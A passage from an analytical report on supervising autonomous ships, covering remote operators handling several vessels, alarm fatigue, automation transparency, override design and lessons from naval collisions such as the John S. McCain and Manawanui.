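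Jamieson and Skraaning's objection carries some weight for ships, because officers are trained professionals too and a laboratory task is a poor model of a bridge. But it supports supervised mode more than full-automation mode. Control-room operators are awake and in front of their instruments when something fails, and often have colleagues beside them. An officer who has just arrived alone on the bridge is also trained, but she may have been asleep when the failure occurred, was not watching the instruments, and has no colleagues beside her. Until someone runs a comparable test with mariners, the cautious assumption is that the trade-off exists and that good training reduces it.

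### When two ships call at once

So far each person has had one ship to save. An operator ashore may be responsible for several, and if two call together, the second has to wait. Its condition becomes

*A*₂ > *T*₁ + *H*₁ + *T*₂ + *S*₂

where *H*₁ is the time the operator spends handling the first ship after understanding its situation. *T*₂ doesn't shrink just because the operator is already at the desk, since the second ship has different traffic around it.

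Suppose both ships are meeting other vessels head-on and call the operator 12 minutes before contact, as in the Japanese simulator. She needs one minute to understand each situation and five to give the first ship its orders and check that the danger is passing. She can therefore give the second ship its first order seven minutes after the call, which is half a minute before the limit for a 60-degree turn but a minute after the limit for a 30-degree one. A third ship calling at the same moment would have to wait 13 minutes for its first order and would collide before receiving it.

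The operator could order the first ship to turn and switch to the second immediately. Both would then turn in time, but nobody would be checking that the first ship's turn had worked. The system could help by listing the calls by deadline, because the ship that calls first isn't always the one with the least time.

In the earlier example of 20 ships and a loosely set detector, an operator received just over four calls a day. If each call takes ten minutes to deal with, she is busy about 3% of the time, and a new call will arrive while she is busy about once a week. Only 1 call in 11 was for a real emergency, so a real emergency would have to wait about once every 12 weeks. False calls do more harm ashore than aboard a single ship, because each one makes the operator unavailable to the other 19 ships.

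This estimate assumes that the calls are independent, which they often won't be. A bank of fog could put every ship in the area outside its limits within minutes. In the opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) makes the same point about weather, traffic and technical failures, and argues that owners should staff for the worst demand they can credibly expect, not for the average workload. Most operators would then have little to do on most days, and paying them would remove much of the saving that makes supervision from shore attractive.

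Small experiments on supervising several ships, including the one by Veitch and colleagues, support some caution. In another, Arholm divided 13 people with maritime experience into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels through four scenarios, three of which contained a deliberate incident. The groups with three and six vessels reported lower awareness and a higher workload than the group with one. Each group had only four or five people, and they used the first version of MARIN's interface, so a better display might have narrowed the gap.

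MUNIN, an early European research project on unmanned ships, suggested six vessels per operator. As Arholm describes the plan, the operator would actively monitor each ship in turn for five minutes, then passively monitor all six for 30 minutes. Each ship would therefore go 55 minutes without active monitoring, more than twice as long as the entire head-on meeting, from first detection at ten miles to passing. The project marked its results on this as inconclusive.

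A more recent Japanese experiment was more reassuring. In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) tracked the eye movements and heart activity of an experienced captain who watched replayed voyages of four ships. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were, but the mental workload stayed stable. However, the replays carried no risk of collision, and the captain did not have to take control of one ship while another also needed attention. Massterly's three-ship trial didn't test this either, because the engineer ashore wasn't navigating.

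Sharing an operator also complicates the approval that Rødseth and colleagues propose. The maximum response time no longer depends only on one ship and its crew, but also on how many other ships the operator is watching and what is happening to them. A ship could meet its condition one day and fail it the next because the owner had given the operator another ship to watch. The approval would need to limit the number of ships per operator, or require a second operator who is free to respond and not already busy with ships in the same fog.

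## Does reporting every decision keep a supervisor informed?

Reporting every decision keeps a supervisor informed only if she has time to read the reports and a reason to keep reading them. After the system sends a report, she still has to notice it, read it and relate it to the traffic around the ship early enough to change the decision if it is wrong.

Asking the supervisor to acknowledge each message doesn't ensure that they read it. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) quotes a bridge officer who told Lloyd's Register that, under pressure, "you just acknowledge alarms without reading it".

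### Showing navigators the system's reasoning

A supervisor will find it hard to predict a system if she sees its actions but not its reasons. Human-factors researchers call a system transparent when it shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed three displays for a collision-avoidance system. They expected supervisors to want the decision first and the evidence for it afterwards, so each display adds an earlier stage of the system's work:

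1. **Decision.** The radar screen shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and announces, for example, a 12-degree turn to starboard to give way.
2. **Decision and analysis.** The screen also marks the ship on a collision course in red, labels the type of encounter, and shows where the supervisor's own ship has room to manoeuvre.
3. **Decision, analysis and input data.** The screen also identifies every vessel detected and shows the state of the sensors.

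Even the simplest display gives more than Bureau Veritas requires, because the supervisor sees the manoeuvre before it happens.

The researchers prepared 70 simulated traffic situations. In the simple ones, the ship could turn either way, while in the complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy limited its choices. The researchers feared that showing everything at once would overload people, but this didn't happen in the controlled experiment that followed, which involved 34 navigators. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

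This is the most relevant evidence for supervised mode, since the participants were navigators and the task was collision avoidance. But the prepared situations put the ship in conflict with at most one other vessel, and none included bad weather or technical failures. The plan was also to show navigators a situation and ask them to evaluate it, which is easier than noticing one in the third hour of a quiet watch.

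Experiments in other fields are mostly favourable too. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies, none of them about ships. Twelve used students or other people without expertise in the field. The benefit depended on what the human had to do:

| The human's task | Studies | Effect of showing more of the system's reasoning |
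|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals, as at A2 | 6 | Better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no added workload |
| Supervise and step in when necessary, as at A3 | 5 | Moderate improvement in awareness and performance |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear |

On a quiet night, a supervisor may do nothing but monitor for hours, which is where the evidence is weakest.

Longer messages were not always better. In one reviewed experiment, people supervised a robot that explained its turns. When the robot also gave the purpose of each turn, the supervisors' workload rose, but their awareness and performance did not improve.

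The most realistic of these studies is Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which put licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews reported better awareness when messages included both what had failed and why, but not when they covered only what had failed. In a third experiment, the automation controlled the whole plant. Crews detected fewer problems in the plant and made fewer checks when separate screens showed what the automation was doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away.

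For ships, this suggests that "turning 30 degrees to starboard for a ship meeting head-on" is a more useful message than "turning 30 degrees to starboard", and that the message belongs on the chart or radar screen the supervisor is already watching. Japan's safety standard, which requires the reasons for each avoidance plan, is better supported on this point than Bureau Veritas's definition.

Some explanations may work better when given before the watch begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave psychology students a simplified ship-collision task and an automated adviser that was right about seven turns in eight. They told 72 students beforehand that the adviser took the collision regulations into account. These students followed its correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study.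 They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%. However, the researchers had changed the adviser as well as the instructions, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw how confident the adviser was in each recommendation. This made no detectable difference to how often they followed the recommendations or how safely they steered. The task was closer to A2 than to supervised mode, because the student chose every manoeuvre. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that adding a confidence score to every message will help a supervisor spot bad decisions.

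### What happens to alarms on working ships

Experiments are short, but a supervisor would receive messages for years. The nearest evidence on how people cope with that comes from ships' alarms.

For *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), Lloyd's Register collected the views of 65 watchkeepers (34 engineers and 31 navigators) on 15 ships run by ten companies. It also analysed engine-room records of more than 40 million alarm events from 11 of the ships. The researchers chose ships for their good safety performance, so the fleet as a whole may do worse. But a third of the ships were cruise ships, which had some of the highest alarm rates, and the engine-room data included no container ships or bulk carriers.

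Observers counted bridge alarms on two modern cruise ships that complied with IMO's bridge alert standard. On an overnight voyage from Minorca to Mallorca, they counted 352 in just under 16 hours, or about 22 an hour. On a passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, there were 163 in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about one a minute. The officers there mostly looked out of the windows instead of at the screens producing the alarms. When asked afterwards, they estimated there had been 50 to 70 alarms.

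Engineers also underestimated how many alarms they received. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports an average of 105 alarms an hour on one cruise ship, where engineers estimated 22. If people remember so few of the alarms they receive, they probably learned nothing from many of them.

The watchkeepers were also asked to sort the ten most typical alarms on their ships by what they did about them:

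| What the watchkeeper does | Bridge | Engine control room |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Opens another screen and monitors something closely | 18.3% | 23.7% |
| Notes useful information | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| Reads it and quickly forgets it | 32% | 16.3% |

The problem looked worse when observed than when recalled. During one cruise ship's departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that crews thought less than 10% of alarms were worth acting on. It also notes that, on the systems studied, an alarm silenced without being acknowledged can't sound again, even if the fault gets worse. Lloyd's Register links alarm fatigue to three accidents, including the blackout of the cruise ship Viking Sky.

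An accurate alarm can lose its value in the same way as a false one. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) describes a passenger ship on which water leaking past the propulsion seals kept an early warning permanently on. The repair required a dry dock and had to wait for the next five-yearly docking, and the watchkeepers learned to ignore the warning. Then, in a storm, the propellers lifted out of the water and oversped, which shut down the propulsion. The rising water from the leak had also triggered the next stage of protection, an emergency seal that prevented the engineers from restoring full power. It took more than an hour for the manufacturer to connect from shore and help them bypass it. The early warning had been correct, but because it was always on, the crew could not tell from it that the leak was getting worse.

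A defender of supervised mode can object that routine reports are not alarms, since they can be silent and don't come from broken sensors. Many of the alarms in the study had mundane causes. On one cruise ship, repairs such as refitting incorrectly installed valves cut the number of alarms by almost half, according to Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026).

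The objection is fair about noise, but supervised mode compares worse with alarms in another way. Navigators said that about a quarter of their typical alarms called for action. If an autonomous navigation system works well, almost none of its reports will call for action. An engineer can also stop a nuisance alarm by repairing a valve, but a supervised ship will keep reporting sound decisions for as long as it makes them.

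Full-automation mode can also produce frequent alarms. On five ships whose engine rooms can run unattended, the share of nights with no alarm between 10 pm and 6 am ranged from 6% to 70%. On the ship with the lowest share, an officer would hardly ever have slept through the night, even though the system was supposed to alert them only when something needed attention.

### One message a minute

Suppose one operator ashore supervises five ships, and each makes twelve reportable decisions an hour. She receives 60 messages an hour. That is twice the limit of 30 alarms an hour that Lloyd's Register took from good practice in other industries, and about the same as the alarm rate on a ship's bridge in the Strait of Gibraltar. That bridge had two officers and two lookouts, who could ignore the screens because they could see out of the windows.

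The load depends on how long each message takes. If *n* ships each send *r* messages an hour, and reading and checking one takes *t* hours, the operator is busy for a share of her time equal to

*u* = *n* × *r* × *t*

If the messages arrive at random and she deals with them in order, each one waits on average *ut* / (2(1 − *u*)) before she gets to it. For the five ships:

| Time spent on each message | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts on a message |
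|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 50 seconds | 83% | About 2 minutes |
| 55 seconds | 92% | About 5 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit |

Glancing at a message takes a few seconds, but comparing a turn with the chart and the other ship's course could easily take 50 seconds. An operator who checks properly is therefore close to the point where slightly longer checks would put her far behind. A five-minute delay can be too long when two ships are meeting head-on, so she has a strong reason to check less carefully in order to keep up.

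A ship would make twelve decisions an hour only during a busy spell. The head-on meeting described earlier produced four messages, so twelve correspond to three such encounters. A ship with 20 encounters a day would send 80 messages, and five such ships would together send one about every three and a half minutes. At 50 seconds each, these messages would take up less than a quarter of the operator's time on average, but her attention matters most during the busy spells.

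### Why people stop checking a reliable system

Even a supervisor with plenty of time may stop reading carefully, as the experiments in Arholm's review suggest.

In supervised mode, an operator who gets one message a minute receives 240 in a four-hour watch. If 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, she will see a bad one about once every four watches. In between, she reads about 1,000 messages that require no action and that she could skip without harm. If a better system made 1 bad decision in 10,000, she would see one about every 42 watches.

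Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that monitoring is an extremely poor use of people. They borrow the car industry's levels, in which the driver must monitor the automation at level 3 but not at level 4. For cars, they would skip straight to level 4, where the car can plan a handover. For warships, they advise designers to avoid both levels if possible, because battle damage could force a sudden handover to someone who is out of practice and doesn't know what has been happening.

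The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and merchant ships rarely suffer battle damage. But it identifies a weakness in treating the two modes as the only choices. People must supervise for long periods in supervised mode, which they do badly, and under full automation they must take over without having followed events.

Explanations may not stop people from relying too much on automation, and could make them rely on it more. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on it. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots who saw more of a system's reasoning checked its proposed flight plans less. This saves time when the plan is good, but a convincing explanation might lead a pilot to accept a bad one.

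The students in the collision task trusted the advice but still caught some of its errors. In the second experiment, they followed correct advice about 75% of the time and wrong advice about 57% of the time. But they chose each manoeuvre themselves, and the adviser was wrong often enough to keep them wary. A supervisor of a good navigation system would have neither reason to stay alert.

### Reporting less than everything

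A system can report more than emergencies without reporting every decision. Four such designs would give the supervisor quite different information about the head-on meeting, in which the ship turned ten minutes before the two would have met:

| Design | What the supervisor learns | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions before acting | The planned turn and the turn back, before either happens | With navigators in simulated traffic; in service on Japan's ships |
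| Departures from plan only | Nothing, unless the turn takes the ship outside its permitted route | At sea, as off-route alarms on crewed ships |
| Detail on request | As much as she asks for | Related displays in a nuclear simulator |
| Periodic summaries | That the ship met another and passed it safely, perhaps half an hour later | Not in any of the experiments described above |

Showing a planned maneuver before the ship makes it gives the supervisor time to object. The system in the example identified the head-on meeting five minutes before it turned, so it could have displayed the planned turn throughout. A single drawing of the planned track would also show the turn back, and could replace all four messages. If other encounters worked the same way, the operator with five ships would receive 15 drawings an hour instead of 60 messages.

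The disadvantage is that plans change. If the other ship keeps altering course, the supervisor may have to follow a series of revised plans, most of which the supervised ship will never carry out. This design has the best evidence of the four because the simplest display by van de Merwe and colleagues shows intentions this way. Japan's ships already display their avoidance plans at sea, although that doesn't show how much the crew take in.

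A system that reports only departures from the plan sends very few messages in open water, but the number also depends on how far the ship may stray before the system reports it. The captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships described the trouble with a narrow limit in a letter that Schliemann-Haug and colleagues reproduce. The company required a marked route all the way to the pier, and the route had to be narrow to avoid covering any dangers. On arrival, the chart system therefore sounded an off-route alarm every 10 or 15 seconds, on a dozen screens that were not synchronised. The helmsman couldn't always hear his orders, and the captain feared the bridge team would miss an important alarm.

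A wider route would have reduced the noise but hidden larger deviations. This design also can't reveal an error in the ship's own position, like the one on the Royal Majesty.

Providing detail on request keeps the routine load low and lets a supervisor find out as much as she likes. But she has to know when to ask, and nothing will prompt her if the system has missed another vessel. The separate screens in the nuclear experiment, the nearest test of this approach, gave discouraging results, although they showed information all the time rather than on request. The automatic switch to a full view in SINTEF's Oslofjord exercise may work better, but only for difficulties the system has recognised.

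Periodic summaries would make the number of messages predictable. Five ships each reporting every half hour would send ten messages an hour, however busy the traffic. Each summary would also give the supervisor a reason to look at that ship, even if nothing had happened. But the head-on meeting took 25 minutes from detection to passing, so it could begin and end between two summaries. Summaries might help a supervisor stay familiar with her ships or brief the next person on watch, but they would come too late for her to stop a bad turn.

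The designs can be combined, and the evidence favours showing the planned track and the reason for it on the main chart, without a sound. The system would make a sound only when the ship had to leave its permitted route, lost a safety margin or needed help. The supervisor could look up every decision but would not have to acknowledge each one. This may not satisfy a strict reading of Bureau Veritas's definition, because the chart informs the supervisor only if she looks at it, but a message also fails to inform her if she acknowledges it without reading it.

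An owner can find out which design works by testing how well the supervisor understands the situation. A standard method is to pause a simulation, hide the screens, and ask what each ship is doing and what it will do next. Asking people how well informed they feel is less reliable. One study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used both methods and found that transparency improved people's answers about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. The test would be most useful late in a long, uneventful watch, with one wrong decision hidden among several hundred good ones.

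## Who can override the system, and when does an override work?

Most of the schemes let humans override the system in both modes. Bureau Veritas lets them take control at any time, while in DNV's scheme humans override a fully autonomous system only in exceptional circumstances. MarineLink reports that IRClass lets the operator intervene in an emergency at all five of its levels. That is narrower than Bureau Veritas's rule because it gives the operator no stated right to reverse an ordinary turn they simply disliked. Lloyd's Register's AL5 of December 2017 is the clearest exception, since it allows no override.

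### What the MASS Code requires

Clause I/4.28 of IMO's MASS Code defines an override as taking over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation. A supervisor who cancels one turn but leaves the system in control has therefore not overridden it, because after an override the supervisor has to steer the ship from then on. Since the definition includes remote operation, an officer on board can override a person ashore as well as a computer.

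Under clause III/16.5, people should be able to override the navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate, work independently of the systems it controls, and give people control immediately. Independence matters because a button that works through the navigation software could fail along with it. Independence is harder to achieve on a ship with nobody aboard, where the override may use the same communication link as everything else. Even when an override works immediately, an officer asleep in her cabin can't use it until she reaches the bridge.

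Under clause II/13.4.3, once an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated human operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The clause applies to the whole ship, including its machinery, but does not specify who decides that the emergency has ended. It may also not cover an imminent collision, which is missing from IMO's list of emergency alarms. If it does not, people would have to rely on III/16.5.

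Control may also move between a ship and a remote operations centre, or between two centres. Clause III/18.2.5 sets conditions for this:

- The locations can exchange and synchronise all the information they need.
- The transfer works even during a failure or an emergency at the centre.
- Only one location can exercise control at a time.
- The centre and the ship both show clearly which location has control.
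- Nobody loses control of the ship during the transfer.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the demand for an immediate override. If one press of a button takes control, a person can act within a second, but can also take control by accident or in the middle of somebody else's manoeuvre.

### What a working override needs

Four things have to be true before an override can help:

1. Somebody knows that an override is needed.
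2. That person knows who or what has control.
3. Their command reaches the rudder and the engines.
4. Enough time remains for the ship to respond.

An override works only if all four conditions hold, so their chances multiply. If each holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the override succeeds about 66% of the time. If the first holds only 30% of the time, success falls to about 22%, and a command path that never failed would raise it only to about 24%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why improving the override control helps little when the person using it often doesn't know that she should intervene.

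Full-automation mode is weakest on the first condition. Suppose the system turns the ship the wrong way but classes the situation as normal, so it sends no message. The override on the bridge works and the officer is authorized to use it, but she is asleep and nothing wakes her.

A defender of full-automation mode can reply that a person who is free to look at any time doesn't depend on prompts. Bureau Veritas permits supervision at A4, and under the MASS Code, operators should be able to check the system whenever it is running. Someone watching the sea may also notice things that no message would cover.

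How well this reply succeeds depends on how often the officer looks at the display. Suppose that in the head-on meeting the system fails to make its turn ten minutes before contact, and the other ship doesn't turn either. The officer could still clear the other ship by half a mile if she ordered a 60-degree turn at least four and a half minutes before contact. If she needs one minute to understand the situation, she has to look within four and a half minutes after the system should have turned. Her chance of doing so is 15% if she checks every half hour and 45% if she checks every ten minutes. To be certain of catching the error, she would have to check every four and a half minutes, which amounts to keeping a watch. The reply therefore works for a fully automated ship with a watchkeeper, but not for one whose officers rely on being called.

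Supervised mode wouldn't have prompted her to override the system in this case either, because its messages can prompt an override when the system makes a bad turn, but not when it fails to make a needed one.

### The John S. McCain

In two naval accidents, people knew that something was wrong but not who had control. Neither ship was autonomous, and both had full bridge teams, so the accidents are evidence about overrides rather than about supervised or fully automated operation.

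On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. A few minutes earlier, the commanding officer had noticed the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, he ordered the crew to move the throttles to a second console, the lee helm. The crew accidentally moved the steering there too.

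The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that steering was available the whole time, but from the other console.

Pressing the ship's emergency override button was the first step in the procedure for a loss of steering. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that pressing it when the helmsman first noticed the problem would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Soule, in a blog post about the investigation, explains why the crew did not press it. The helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering, an emergency station at the stern. The officer of the deck skipped the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode.

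Instead, the crew shifted steering control five times in two minutes between the wheel, the console beside it and aft steering, according to The Diplomat (2017). While aft steering had control, someone there briefly turned the rudders to port, towards the tanker. The crew had also slowed only the port propeller, which tightened the turn. The ships collided within three minutes of the destroyer's turn to port.

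The button would have made the second condition unnecessary, because whoever pressed it at the helm would have regained steering without having to work out which station had it. But an override of this kind helps only if people know what it does, and the NTSB found that the crew's training didn't cover basic tasks such as transferring control between stations.

The NTSB also found that backup manual mode had removed a safeguard and allowed one station to take the steering unilaterally. It recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. This suggests a way to reconcile the MASS Code's two demands. Safeguards can slow routine transfers slightly, while a separate emergency override gives control at once.

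The tanker also had an override problem. Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), records that the tanker was on autopilot, although its company's procedures called for manual steering in the strait. A helmsman had moved close to the wheel, ready to take over. When the destroyer turned, the bridge team presumed it would pass safely ahead. The master later went to the engine controls, intending to stop, but the lever did not reach "stop" until 40 seconds after the collision.

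Everyone on the tanker knew who had control, but the master lacked the information he needed to act, partly because the destroyer hadn't announced its steering trouble by radio. The NTSB thought he couldn't reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid the collision.

### The Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand naval ship Manawanui was surveying the seabed near a reef off Samoa. Its crew tried to turn away from the reef while the autopilot was still holding the ship on a course towards it. New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs the sequence to the second from the bridge recorder:

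| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes back into autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern, at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with both thrusters still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives on the bridge |
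| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first failed turn and hitting the reef, and overriding the system required one action. Everybody on board survived, but the ship later caught fire, capsized and sank.

The ship had been changing steering modes so often that a busy officer could easily lose track. According to the Court's reconstruction, it was in hand steering at 18:04, in autopilot at 18:06, in hand steering again at 18:11 and back in autopilot at 18:13. The Court worked out most of this from how the thrusters moved, because in autopilot the port thruster pointed fore and aft while the starboard one steered.

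The Manawanui's crew mistakenly blamed a thruster fault, the Chief of Navy said in RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024). Even for a thruster fault, the correct first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. As on the John S. McCain, nobody took the first step of the emergency procedure, which would have worked whether or not the crew understood the problem.

The officer's other orders probably did harm, because the thrusters seem to have accepted his orders for power but not for direction. The ship had been making about six knots, and it sped up as he called for more power. A partly working override can therefore be worse than none, especially if the person believes it has worked fully. The commanding officer had 39 seconds before the ship struck. She heard on arrival that the engines were at full astern, so she had little reason to ask about the autopilot.

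The MASS Code's rules on transfer of control would deal with the John S. McCain's problem better than with the Manawanui's, because they call for a clear indication of which location has control. Control stayed on the Manawanui's bridge throughout, and the crew needed to know whether a person or the autopilot was steering. The task status indicators the Code also calls for might fill this gap, but an owner would do better to require a prominent display of the steering mode wherever somebody can steer.

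A designer could also make the controls themselves trigger the override, so that a firm movement of the steering lever disengages the system. On the Manawanui, this would have made the officer's first override attempt succeed. But somebody leaning on the lever could disengage the system by accident, so the system would need to announce the change loudly.

### When the override works too late

As the cargo ship BBC Africa left a channel on 25 August 2023, its crew transferred steering from the bridge wing, at the side of the ship, to the centre console, and the rudder swung hard to port. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the chief officer pressed the normal button several times without success. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but the ship still hit a moored bulk carrier. According to The Maritime Executive, the BBC Africa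 had just released its escort tug, which was another means of stopping the swing.

| Ship | Knew that it had to act | Knew who or what had control | Had a working command path | Had enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John S. McCain | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, if the crew had pressed the button at once |
| Alnic MC | Only when it was too late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manawanui | Yes | No | Yes, once out of autopilot | Probably |
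| BBC Africa | Yes | Unclear | Only through the emergency override | No |

Every ship in the table had a means of taking control that worked or would have worked. These three accidents can't show how often overrides fail, because an override that prevents a collision rarely leads to an investigation. But they suggest that a certificate confirming that a ship has an override button covers only the easiest part of making an override work. A drill in which the crew has to discover that the autopilot is on, or that another console controls the steering, would test the harder parts.

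The most useful report in these accidents would have been about who or what was in control, which the definitions of supervised and fully automated mode don't mention. A message such as "autopilot holding course 340" might have saved the Manawanui if it had appeared when the officer tried to turn. Supervised mode, as Bureau Veritas defines it, wouldn't necessarily produce that message, because holding a course may not count as a decision.

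### Mistaken overrides

People can also override a system that is right. In the head-on meeting, suppose the supervisor sees her ship swing to starboard, misjudges the situation and steers back to port. If the other ship turns to its own starboard, as the regulations require, both ships will head for the same water. An intervention of this kind occurred on the John S. McCain, when a rudder order from aft steering turned the ship further towards the tanker.

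Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a system's decisions is bad, and a supervisor overrides 90% of the bad decisions and 0.5% of the good ones. In 100,000 decisions, she corrects 90 bad ones and wrongly overrides about 500 good ones. Her overrides do more good than harm only if the average mistaken override is less than about 18% as harmful as an uncorrected bad decision. If a better system makes only 1 bad decision in 10,000, that limit falls below 2%.

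In open water the supervisor could probably meet even the stricter limit, because most mistaken overrides would only delay the ship a few minutes and use some extra fuel, but she might not meet it in a crowded strait. There is some reason for concern, since students in the second collision-avoidance experiment by Pharmer and colleagues went against correct advice about a quarter of the time. They were novices choosing their own manoeuvres, though, and a trained supervisor who has to interrupt a working system would presumably reject correct decisions less often.

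Supervised mode creates more opportunities for this mistake, because each message gives the supervisor a decision to judge. In full-automation mode a person rarely intervenes, but usually does so in an emergency, with little time and incomplete information. It is unclear which mode would cause more harm through mistaken overrides, and nobody appears to have measured this on ships.

Asking the person to confirm an override would catch some errors. The MASS Code provides for confirmation "where necessary", but it also calls for control to pass immediately, and clause III/16.5 makes no exception for an override that the system calculates to be dangerous. It is probably better to give the person control at once and keep the system's planned track on the screen, so that she can see what she interrupted and hand control back if the plan was sound.

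### Who answers for intervening, or for failing to?

Under the MASS Code, the master stays responsible for a ship even when someone else takes control of it. A remote operator who overrides the system controls the rudder within a second, but command passes to a new master only after that person has had time to understand the situation. Until then, the operator may be steering while the current master is responsible for the result. The Code therefore calls for clear lines of authority between the people on board and those ashore.

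It also calls for developers, deployers and operators of the software to have accountability mechanisms, and for the software to be traceable to them. These clauses don't specify how to divide the blame between a master who failed to intervene and a company whose system made the bad decision.

Shephard Media's *‘Sudden turn’ by US warship led to collision* reports that by January 2018 the commander of the destroyer John S. McCain faced charges over the collision, including negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. A charge concerns one person's conduct, while a safety investigation is meant to prevent future accidents. Singapore's investigators expressly warn against using their report to assign blame.

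On an autonomous ship, the mode would affect who looks responsible for a bad decision. In supervised mode, the log could record that the system reported a bad turn at 02:10 and the supervisor did nothing, so she would look at fault even if she received 60 reports that hour. In full-automation mode, the log would have no record of anyone telling her, so attention should move to the owner who chose the mode and the designers who decided what counted as an emergency. Reporting every decision can shift responsibility onto a supervisor without giving her a realistic chance to act on the reports.

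Blame also affects how people behave before an accident. Supervisors will hesitate when the system is wrong if the owner disciplines them for unnecessary overrides, and they will interrupt good manoeuvres to protect themselves if it punishes only failures to intervene. A sensible owner would set out in advance when a supervisor should take control, and would not punish one who did so in good faith but was mistaken. It would also limit how many decisions each supervisor has to check, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for decisions they had no time to read.
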